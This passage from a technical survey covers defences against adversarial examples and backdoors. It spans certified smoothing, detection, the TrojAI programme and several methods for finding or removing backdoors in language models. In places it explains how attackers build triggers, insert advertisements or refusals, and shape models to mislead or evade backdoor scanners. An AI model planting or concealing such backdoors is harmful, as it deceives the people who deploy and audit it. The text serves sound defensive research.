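Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 with eighteen new kinds of alteration and the full ImageNet collection. They reported plain accuracy averaged over eight kinds, and used human volunteers to check that the altered images were still recognisable.

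| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Accuracy, eight unforeseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_2$ | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2 is a newer and larger network than ResNet-50. It had no adversarial training and no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ alterations, but it did better on the unforeseen kinds of alteration than either of the hardened ResNets. The best model in the comparison, DINOv2, also had no adversarial training. It learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images and reached about 27% accuracy, which means it still got nearly three in four altered images wrong. General progress in computer vision has therefore brought some robustness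 that nobody designed for a particular attack, but not enough to make these models secure.

A defender can also train a model on a wider range of alterations. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that learns to generate noise covering several norms at once. It reached 51.1% accuracy on unforeseen kinds of alteration, compared with 21.4% for the best model of the same design trained on a single norm.

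*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the largest recent test of this sort. It adapted 40 pretrained networks to six image collections, using two forms of adversarial training and three training schedules, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All the training used $\ell_\infty$ alterations of at most 4/255. The tests also used $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ alterations and ordinary damage such as blur, snow and compression. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled collections often did best, even though many researchers now prefer networks based on attention. Choosing the right starting network is useful to a defender because it requires no extra knowledge of the attack.

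Outside image recognition, the newest results are less encouraging. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows malware detector that its operators update each month as malware changes. They considered two kinds of attacker. The first has full access to the detector and alters the numbers that describe a program to it. The second has query access and alters the program itself while keeping it working. Without a defence, the first attack succeeded 100% of the time and the second 13%. Training against each one cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one gave no protection against the other. Published defences for models updated in this way assume the first kind of attacker, and researchers had tested them only on images. Someone distributing malware needs a program that runs, so those defences may do little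 to stop them.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks on systems that detect network intruders from 56% to 25%. The improvement varied with the type of attack and the examples used in training, so some types of attack may still succeed often despite the lower average.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar split in models that score texts, including those that rank search results and the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Training on swapped words made the models more robust to other word swaps, but its effects on robustness to inserted passages were weak, mixed or even harmful. Training on inserted passages helped most clearly against insertions and usually helped less against swaps, although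 in reward models it carried over to swaps quite well.

### Defending against several kinds at once

Training against every plausible kind of alteration may not protect a defender who can't predict which kind will be used. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this approach can fail even on a very simple task, because the features that resist one kind of alteration may be the ones that another kind destroys.

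In their task, the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals the label, and a large number of weak features each correlate with it very slightly. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 times the label, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sum is right more than 99% of the time.

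An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the sum by 600, from $+300$ to $-300$, which reverses the answer, but can barely change the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but can move the sum only from 300 to 298. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist $\ell_\infty$ and on the weak ones to resist $\ell_1$. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below one half across the two attacks. Always answering $+1$ also gives an error of one half. They prove a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ alterations paired with small rotations and shifts.

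Different kinds of alteration conflicted less on real images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on $\ell_\infty$ alterations kept 71% accuracy against them. Its accuracy fell to 16% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each image, and to 9% when the choice was between $\ell_\infty$ and rotating or shifting the picture. Training on both kinds in each pair raised these figures to 61% and 66%. Results from specialised models suggest that accuracy could have reached 66% and 71% without this conflict, about five points higher in each case.

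Results were worse on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which many researchers considered an easy case. Separate models resisted $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ alterations well, but the best single model got only about half the digits right when the attacker could choose among the three. Part of the trouble was that training had changed the models in a way that stopped the search in step 2 from finding adversarial examples, although many still existed.

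A list of permitted alterations also leaves out their combinations. When an attacker combined a weaker $\ell_\infty$ alteration with a smaller rotation, accuracy fell from 66% to 56% on CIFAR-10 and from 84% to 63% on MNIST, even though the models had trained on both kinds of alteration. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds on the list.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that methods for resisting several attacks have generally assumed that the defender knows all of them beforehand. It studies how to update a hardened model when a new kind of attack appears, so the defender needs to notice a new attack quickly rather than predict it. This suits a malware detector that already gets monthly updates, but the first targets of a new attack are still unprotected.

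Purification does not require the defender to list possible alterations in advance. The defender passes each input through a generative model, which redraws it as a typical image of the kind it has learned, and then classifies the result. The defender hopes that redrawing the image removes the alteration, whatever norm the attacker used. In the comparisons in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification generalised better than adversarial training to unseen norms, but adversarial training held up better when the norm and size stayed the same and only the method of attack changed.

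Purification doesn't require the defender to guess the attack, but it does require good knowledge of ordinary inputs. Using a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to protect a CIFAR-100 classifier significantly reduced both clean and robust accuracy, because the model could generate only the kinds of images it had been trained on.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed one by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no alteration with an $\ell_2$ size below

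$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so

$$R \approx \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

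With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget could change a single value by about 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each, and the answer would still be "cat".

The proof works because an alteration only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the share of "cat" answers can't fall far. With two classes, the lowest it can fall to is

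$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, an alteration of size 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to as low as 75%. An alteration of size 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, which ties the vote.

More noise makes the radius larger if the vote stays the same. Doubling $\sigma$ to 1 would double the radius to 1.28. But noise also hides the picture, so the vote usually gets closer. If the shares changed to 70% and 20%, the radius would be 0.68, barely larger than the original 0.64, and at 60% and 30% it would be only 0.39. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

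| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Images certified correct at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The defender has to set $\sigma$ before any attack arrives, so they need a rough idea of how large the alterations will be. A low $\sigma$ certifies more images at small radii, while a high $\sigma$ reduces accuracy in exchange for protection that may never be needed. The defender also can't calculate $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate them by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each image. This makes every certified answer slow and leaves a small, adjustable chance that a certificate is wrong.

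Unlike adversarial training, smoothing requires no assumption about how the attacker searches for an alteration, and it gives each input its own radius. But it does fix the norm, because this type of noise protects against $\ell_2$ alterations. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the best possible, because for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed answer that changes. Turning a photograph by a few degrees usually moves it far outside the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

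### Why formal verification has not scaled

Formal verification aims to prove that an ordinary network, without added noise, gives the same answer for every permitted alteration of an input. Exact methods either prove this or find an alteration that changes the answer, but they are hard to use on large networks. A standard unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so it behaves in one of two ways. If the permitted alterations can push 20 units either way, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 units there are about $10^{30}$. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but as of 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, developers had to train the network in a way that limited what it could learn.

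Conservative methods are faster because they track only a range of possible values through each layer, but these ranges grow too wide. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from $-1$ to 1. After many layers, the calculated range of outputs may include a wrong answer that no permitted alteration can produce, and the method then fails to certify a safe input. In 2019, none of these methods had proved practical on a network large enough for ImageNet, which is why Cohen and colleagues turned to smoothing.

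Two years later, certified accuracy was still well below the accuracy measured in tests. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_\infty$ alterations of up to 4/255. The best adversarially trained classifier scored about 79% in tests at the same size. These are different networks, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in robustness and not just the difficulty of proving it. Even with faster verification, the defender would still have to decide which alterations to cover.

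### Detecting alterations instead

It might seem easier to notice that someone has tampered with an input than to classify it correctly anyway. Tramèr proves that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for every alteration of size up to $\varepsilon$, either rejects the altered image or still gets it right. Someone could then use the detector to build a classifier that gets every alteration of size up to $\varepsilon/2$ right, without rejecting anything:

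1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image. The image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and the detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

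For a deep network, the search in step 2 would take an impractical amount of computing, so nobody can use this classifier. The theorem therefore shows that if a good detector exists, so does a good but extremely slow classifier, which leaves open the possibility of a good, fast detector. Tramèr thinks such a classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one, because a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing does. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do far worse on new ones. This argument is reasonable but isn't a proof, and Tramèr says the question is open.

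The result is most useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr compared 14 detectors with the best classifiers known at half the alteration size, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ size of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to handle alterations of handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. At that size an attacker can turn one digit into another, so no detector could succeed.

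Results for certified defences, whose accuracy figures are guaranteed to be correct, match the theorem closely. The best certified detector was 37% accurate for alterations of up to 8/255, while the classifier was 39% accurate for alterations of up to 4/255. Detection may therefore let a defender cover alterations about twice as large, but the defender still has to choose a measure of distance. The theorem also requires a proper distance, so it doesn't apply to stickers and patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size isn't one.

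### Attackers who respond to the defence

Most of the 14 detectors seemed more effective than they were because their designers had tested them on a fixed set of attacks. Anyone who relies on such a test assumes that attackers won't change their methods after learning about the defence. This assumption is easy to miss because it isn't part of the norm or $\varepsilon$, and an attacker can adapt while staying within both.

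In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods that relied on properties supposed to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images. They concluded that these properties weren't intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors even missed attacks by someone who knew nothing about them and so could not adapt to them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to an input affect the loss, and many attacks use it to choose which changes to make. These defences made the gradient useless for this purpose but did not remove the adversarial examples, and the researchers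 found that attackers can get around defences of this type. The MNIST models that Tramèr and Boneh trained on several norms unintentionally had a similar fault.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, but many of the tests were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that such tests can't be automated. How well a defence does in a test therefore depends partly on the skill and effort of the tester, who is often its designer. In 2025, researchers re-tested twelve defences for language models against adaptive attackers and got past most of them.

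Newer papers at least address the problem seriously. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a detection paper from November, includes attackers with full knowledge of the defence as a central part of its evaluation.

Adversarial training has lasted better than the defences in these re-evaluations. In 2021, Tramèr called it the only defence without a proof to have stood the test of time. This is probably because the model already trains against an attacker who adapts, as each search in step 2 targets its latest version. An attacker who learns that a company uses adversarial training gains few new options within the chosen norm and size, so it is easier to try an alteration outside them.

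## Knowing what a backdoor looks like

Nobody can search a model for every backdoor it might contain, so defences look for particular traces, such as a group of odd training examples or a small patch that triggers the backdoor on any image. An attacker who knows which trace a defence looks for can try to avoid leaving it.

### Poisoned examples that stand apart

Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed in 2018, relies on a network representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label. If a dog with a trigger has the label "cat", the network learns to reach that label through the trigger instead of through ears and whiskers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the internal representation $h(x_i)$ of each example, a long list of numbers from one of the later layers. Within each class, the method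 finds the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most. It then scores every example by its squared distance from the class average $\bar h$ in that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

Suppose a share $p$ of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned averages are a distance $d$ apart in some direction, and each group has a variance of 1. The total variance in that direction is $1 + p(1-p)d^2$. With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 10$, it is 10, so the direction stands out from others with a variance of 1. The squared distance from the overall average in that direction is about 2 for clean examples and 82 for poisoned ones, on average. With $d = 1$, the variance is only 1.09, and ordinary differences between pictures could easily hide the attack.

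Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits each class's representations into two groups and flags the class as suspicious if one group is much smaller than the other. This assumes that a clean class doesn't divide that way by itself, but a class of dogs with many adults and a few puppies might.

The separation also depends on how the network was trained. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, compared two networks on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in a network pretrained on ImageNet, but were thoroughly mixed with the clean images in one that started from random parameters.

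Clean-label attacks are even harder to detect, because the poisoned examples belong to the class they are labelled with. In 2021, Giorgio Severi and co-workers attacked malware classifiers using harmless files that carried a hidden mark and the correct label "harmless". The classifiers learned to associate the mark with harmless files, so malware carrying it could evade detection. The researchers tried spectral signatures, clustering and a general outlier detector as defences, but none was reliable. The attack was hardest to stop when the marked files blended in with ordinary ones.

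### The smallest trigger that works

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, examines the finished model instead of the training data. It assumes that a backdoor gives the attacker a shortcut into one class, so a much smaller change is enough to move images into that class than into any other. For each class $t$, the method looks for the smallest pattern that sends every available image there:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

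The mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to replace, and the pattern $\Delta$ sets what to replace it with. $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the model assigns all the altered images to class $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

An outlier test then compares the masks. Suppose a model has ten classes, and nine of the masks cover 60, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 75 and 78 pixels, while the tenth covers 15. The median size is 69, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 7.4. The tenth mask is $54/7.4 \approx 7.3$ of these units below the median, well past the usual threshold of 2. The next smallest mask is 1.2 units below.

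The test needs enough ordinary classes for comparison. A malware classifier with two classes gives two masks whose sizes are equally far from their median, so both score 0.67 however small one mask is, and the test can never flag the model.

The search also fails if no small, fixed pattern exists. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reconstruction methods work on reusable patches but struggle when an attacker computes a new trigger for each image. A small mask also can't reproduce a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a US government programme on backdoors, describes an attack that uses naturally occurring objects, such as a red car, as triggers. The attacker changes only the labels of pictures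 that already contain the object.

One experiment in the programme shows how much a wrong assumption about a backdoor can weaken detection. The trigger was split between a picture and a question about it, and the backdoor worked only if both halves were present. Earlier detection methods reached an AUC of 0.6, not far above guessing, while a search that reconstructed both halves together reached 0.92.

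FeatureRE widens the search by looking for a pattern in the network's internal representation instead of in the pixels, which lets it find triggers that warp an image or change its style. It identified backdoored models with 93% accuracy. But searches like this still usually follow gradients, so they need the model's output to change in a way that guides them as a guess gets closer to the trigger. Another team in the programme showed that attackers can shape the model's behaviour near the trigger to mislead such a search without weakening the attack.

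### Detectors trained on other models

A defender can train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models instead of describing what a backdoor looks like. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) is the best-known method of this kind and has the same basic design as the detector in *ARCGEN*. The defender trains thousands of small models as examples. Choosing their backdoors at random makes the detector less dependent on any one attack, but it still relies on future backdoored models producing outputs like those of the examples.

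Other trained detectors examine the model's parameters directly, which is fast because they don't need to run the model. Reese and colleagues found that this works best on small models for which the defender has a reference set. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to measure. It also helps if all the models were derived from the same original model, because the detector can then examine what changed.

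The need for example models is a serious obstacle. One detector of backdoored image classifiers gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of models used to train it. Someone who wants to check a large language model can't train thousands of others for comparison.

Trained detectors can generalise if they measure something that most backdoors have in common. In one test, game-playing agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and a trigger made the backdoored agents seek the lava out. A detector learned how strongly each part of what an agent saw pushed the agent towards or away from an action. Clean agents showed a strong push away from lava that the backdoored agents lacked. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a new version of the game without any adjustment.

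### What TrojAI tested

Researchers who test their own defences usually know which attack they are facing. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme that removed part of that advantage. NIST ran the tests. The programme concentrated on finished models because a buyer often can't see the data or control the training.

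In each detection round, teams got a set of models labelled as clean or backdoored. They wrote a detector and sent it to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on machines without internet access. Teams could submit about twice a day, so NIST kept a further set of models to check whether teams were just adapting their detectors to the test. NIST built 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

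Entrants therefore didn't know the trigger in any hidden model, but they had examples of how the organisers made backdoors. A defender facing a real attacker has no such examples. NIST later made the competition harder by releasing fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

The table shows the best result among three leading teams in six of the rounds.

| Task and date of round | Models given to entrants | Best AUC |
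|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Detection was less dependable than the best entry suggests. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The low score in the network-traffic round may be due to its clean-label attack, but entrants also had few training models and less experience in that field.

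Search time was also a problem. Some image backdoors affected only one class, such as one that turned only stop signs into speed-limit signs. To find these, a defender has to search every pair of classes in both directions, or 90 searches for ten classes. K-Arm, a tool from a team led by Purdue University, concentrated on the searches that were making progress and took 62% to 99% less time than two earlier scanners. For models that locate objects in a picture, adapted versions of older scanners took about 50 hours each, while the rules allowed ten minutes. A scanner designed for the task finished within the limit.

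Entrants struggled with false alarms throughout. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look as if a trigger caused them, and adversarial examples cause similar mistakes. NIST tried to reduce the confusion by making its models as accurate and robust as it reasonably could, but entrants still had to write filters to remove false alarms. A buyer can't expect every supplier to be as careful, so these detectors would probably do worse on models from the open market.

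Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also found that a detector for one kind of data often failed on another, and that adapting even a good idea from images to text took a lot of work. Models often had natural backdoors, which made it harder to distinguish an attack from a fault.

The programme had less success with repair. In a December 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the leading entry for language models left backdoors working 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing.

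### Searching a language model

The perfect detection score for language models came from a test set of only 12 models, and the organisers found that their own backdoors were too easy to spot. The score is therefore weak evidence against the final report's warning that language models are a "security crisis". Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response. For example, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it was given the word "mercury".

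The Purdue team's BAIT took advantage of the fixed response. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_k$. The model then tends to continue the sequence once it has started, even if the trigger is missing, so

$$P(y_{i+1} \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

is unusually high for ordinary prompts $x$. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible $y_1$ and looks for a continuation that the model gives with great confidence regardless of the prompt. It doesn't need to find the trigger. In a wider test on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, while adapted methods that searched for a trigger averaged 0.61.

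BAIT depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce one particular text. The organisers later built backdoors that made a model answer the question properly and then switch to an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements varied between answers and often suited the question, so there was no fixed sentence to recover. Triggers can also be topics, such as computer science, instead of particular words, as Reese and colleagues describe.

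Two newer methods focus on the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Its detector, Unmask, relies on the trigger shifting the model's initial predictions. It found backdoors triggered by common words such as "please" every time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Encouragingly, when an attacker in a test trained the model to hide this shift, the attack became much less successful. Once Unmask had identified the triggers, further training cut average attack success from 95% to 1%.

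*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for trigger words in the parameters of fine-tuned models and edits the parameters to remove the words' influence. In a control experiment, removing the influence of a random word also cut attack success, from 100% to 65% on average, though the reduction varied widely. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the model rather than from finding the trigger.

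### Removing what nobody has found

In November, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab on three ways to disable backdoors in language models. The one for defenders who know least comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. It requires no knowledge of the trigger and no clean copy of the model for comparison. The procedure has four steps:

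1. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns from clean text, and the other learns from the same text plus an invented backdoor. Each pair uses a different trigger and response.
2. The defender subtracts the parameters of the clean-trained copy from those of its partner. Both started with the unknown backdoor, so it largely cancels out, leaving the changes that the invented one caused.
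3. A score picks out the parts of the network that changed most and in the most similar way across the six pairs.
4. The defender resets or removes those parts in the suspect model and trains it briefly on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change to part $j$ in pair $i$, and there are $N$ pairs, the score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| \;+\; \lambda\, A_j$$

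Here $A_j$ is the average agreement in direction between pairs, with disagreement counted as zero, and $\lambda$ is a small weight.

Li and Kim tested the method on five attacks. In one experiment, the backdoors made a model with 7 billion parameters refuse ordinary requests, and the method cut average attack success from 82% to 7%. It did less well on the version with 13 billion parameters, where attacks that had worked 75% to 100% of the time still worked 19% to 32% of the time when the defender treated the whole model.

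The method still assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same parts of the network as the invented ones. In the paper's illustration, this assumption looks easy to satisfy because the attacker's backdoor and the invented ones all make the model insult the user when it sees a made-up two-word name. A backdoor with a very different purpose would be a harder test. The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also relies on similarity inside the network, but only between backdoors with the same goal.

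The defender also has to decide how much of the network to reset. Li and Kim reset 3% of the relevant parts in the smaller model and 8% in the larger, but a defender who has never seen the backdoor in action has little basis for choosing. Another of their tests casts some doubt on the idea of a shared signature. Scoring parts only by the size of the change left attack success at 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score, while scoring only by agreement left it at 77%. Agreement between the pairs mainly helped to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

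*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) gives some independent support for using one backdoor against another. The researchers put eight backdoors into language models, trained the models to ignore one known trigger, and found that other backdoors weakened too. They compared the results with models that had only received more clean training, since that alone may remove a backdoor.

Antipov also describes a method for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people share to give a model a new skill. The method finds the directions in which a backdoor acts and removes them mathematically, which is called projection. Attack success reportedly fell from nearly 100% to less than 10%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes similar work on models that handle both pictures and text, and reports 0% attack success after treatment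 for six attacks on two models.

But a direction that carries a backdoor may be hard to distinguish from one that carries a useful skill. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) applied projection to a harmless adapter that had learned to give short replies to commands, and this damaged the skill. The paper recommends testing adapters' behaviour first and treating only the suspicious ones, but that requires the detection that removal was supposed to avoid.

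Other methods for adapters make different assumptions. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) needs a trusted copy of the original model but no knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored adapter shifts the internal direction that governs whether a model refuses a request more than a clean adapter does. Five backdoored adapters behaved as expected, but the comparison included only one clean adapter, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. A backdoor that slips advertisements into answers might not affect refusals at all. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) needs no trusted copy but assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, which suits someone who has caught an attack and wants to repair the damage.

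### Defences that work on opposite attacks

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested existing defences on both clean-label attacks and dirty-label ones, in which the poisoned examples have false labels. The table shows attack success on the language model Qwen2.5-7B when it sorted news articles by topic. The trigger was either a rare word or a writing style.

| Defence | Dirty-label, rare word | Dirty-label, style | Clean-label, rare word | Clean-label, style |
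|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| BEEAR | 7% | 16% | 87% | 91% |
| CROW | 9% | 15% | 86% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 89% | 95% | 19% | 30% |
| DeCE | 49% | 58% | 54% | 64% |

Changing the trigger from a word to a style made only a modest difference, but changing the labels in the poisoned data reversed the ranking of the defences. BEEAR and CROW stopped most dirty-label attacks and hardly any clean-label ones, while RepGuard did the opposite. DeCE worked against both kinds, but not well. A defender who tested BEEAR only on dirty-label attacks could try many triggers and wrongly conclude that it works against backdoors in general.

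A defender could run BEEAR and RepGuard together, but these results don't show whether one would interfere with the other. The combination also wouldn't cover every attack. Chen, Sun and colleagues complain that language-model defences tend to cover few kinds of trigger or fail against harder attacks, including those with several triggers and those with none.

### Trapping a backdoor during training

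A defender who controls training can try to influence where the model stores a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues propose a method for image classifiers called Trapping and Removing. They say it needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor and no extra data. They add a small branch that runs from the input to the classifier, bypassing most of the network. In early training, this branch learns the backdoor faster than the main network, because a repeated trigger is simpler than the many features of real objects. After training, the defender removes the branch.

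The difficulty is that the branch also learns some honest examples, and the main network must not lose them. The method therefore weights the two predictions by their entropy $E$, which is high when a prediction is uncertain:

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{branch}}}$$

If the main network has an entropy of 0.8 on an image and the branch has 0.2, the main network gets 80% of the weight and has to learn an image that the branch has already learned. This keeps clean images from being lost, but it also pushes the main network towards learning the poisoned ones, so the method adds penalties to keep the two parts from representing an image in the same way or predicting the same class for it.

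Zhu and colleagues tested the method against ten attacks on four image collections and report that it did better than ten other defences. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or even whether anyone has poisoned the data. But the method assumes that the backdoor is easier to learn than the real task. They acknowledge that a complex trigger may be too hard for the small branch to learn quickly, and that the main network can then learn the backdoor instead. The penalties are partly meant to prevent this.

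Antipov describes another method that applies a similar idea to language models. It adds several specialised blocks during training, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them and switches that block off before the model is used. The method was tested on four families of models and three kinds of attack, and in most of the tests attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which changes only the instructions that accompany the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of secure code and 6,000 of insecure code. The requests for insecure code contained a trigger. During training, the researchers added an instruction telling the model that it behaves maliciously when the user's message contains an unusual token. The instruction already accounts for the insecure code, so the model is less likely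 to learn to write it without being told to. When the researchers left out the instruction after training, the trigger was largely ineffective.

The defender doesn't need to know the exact trigger or which examples are poisoned. A vaguer instruction that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" in response to an unusual token also worked. But instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the defender must at least suspect a backdoor and guess roughly what sets it off. An instruction about unusual tokens may not help if the trigger is a writing style or a topic.

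## Knowing how much of the training data is poisoned

Some defences limit the damage from poisoned examples without reliably identifying them, but only if there aren't too many. The defender therefore has to guess how much of the training data an attacker controls. This guess may be an explicit setting or implicit in a design choice, such as how many models to train.

### How many examples to drop

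Early in training, an image classifier tends to get more of the clean examples right than the bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, used this difference to decide which examples to keep. Their method tries to minimise the trimmed loss, which counts only a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

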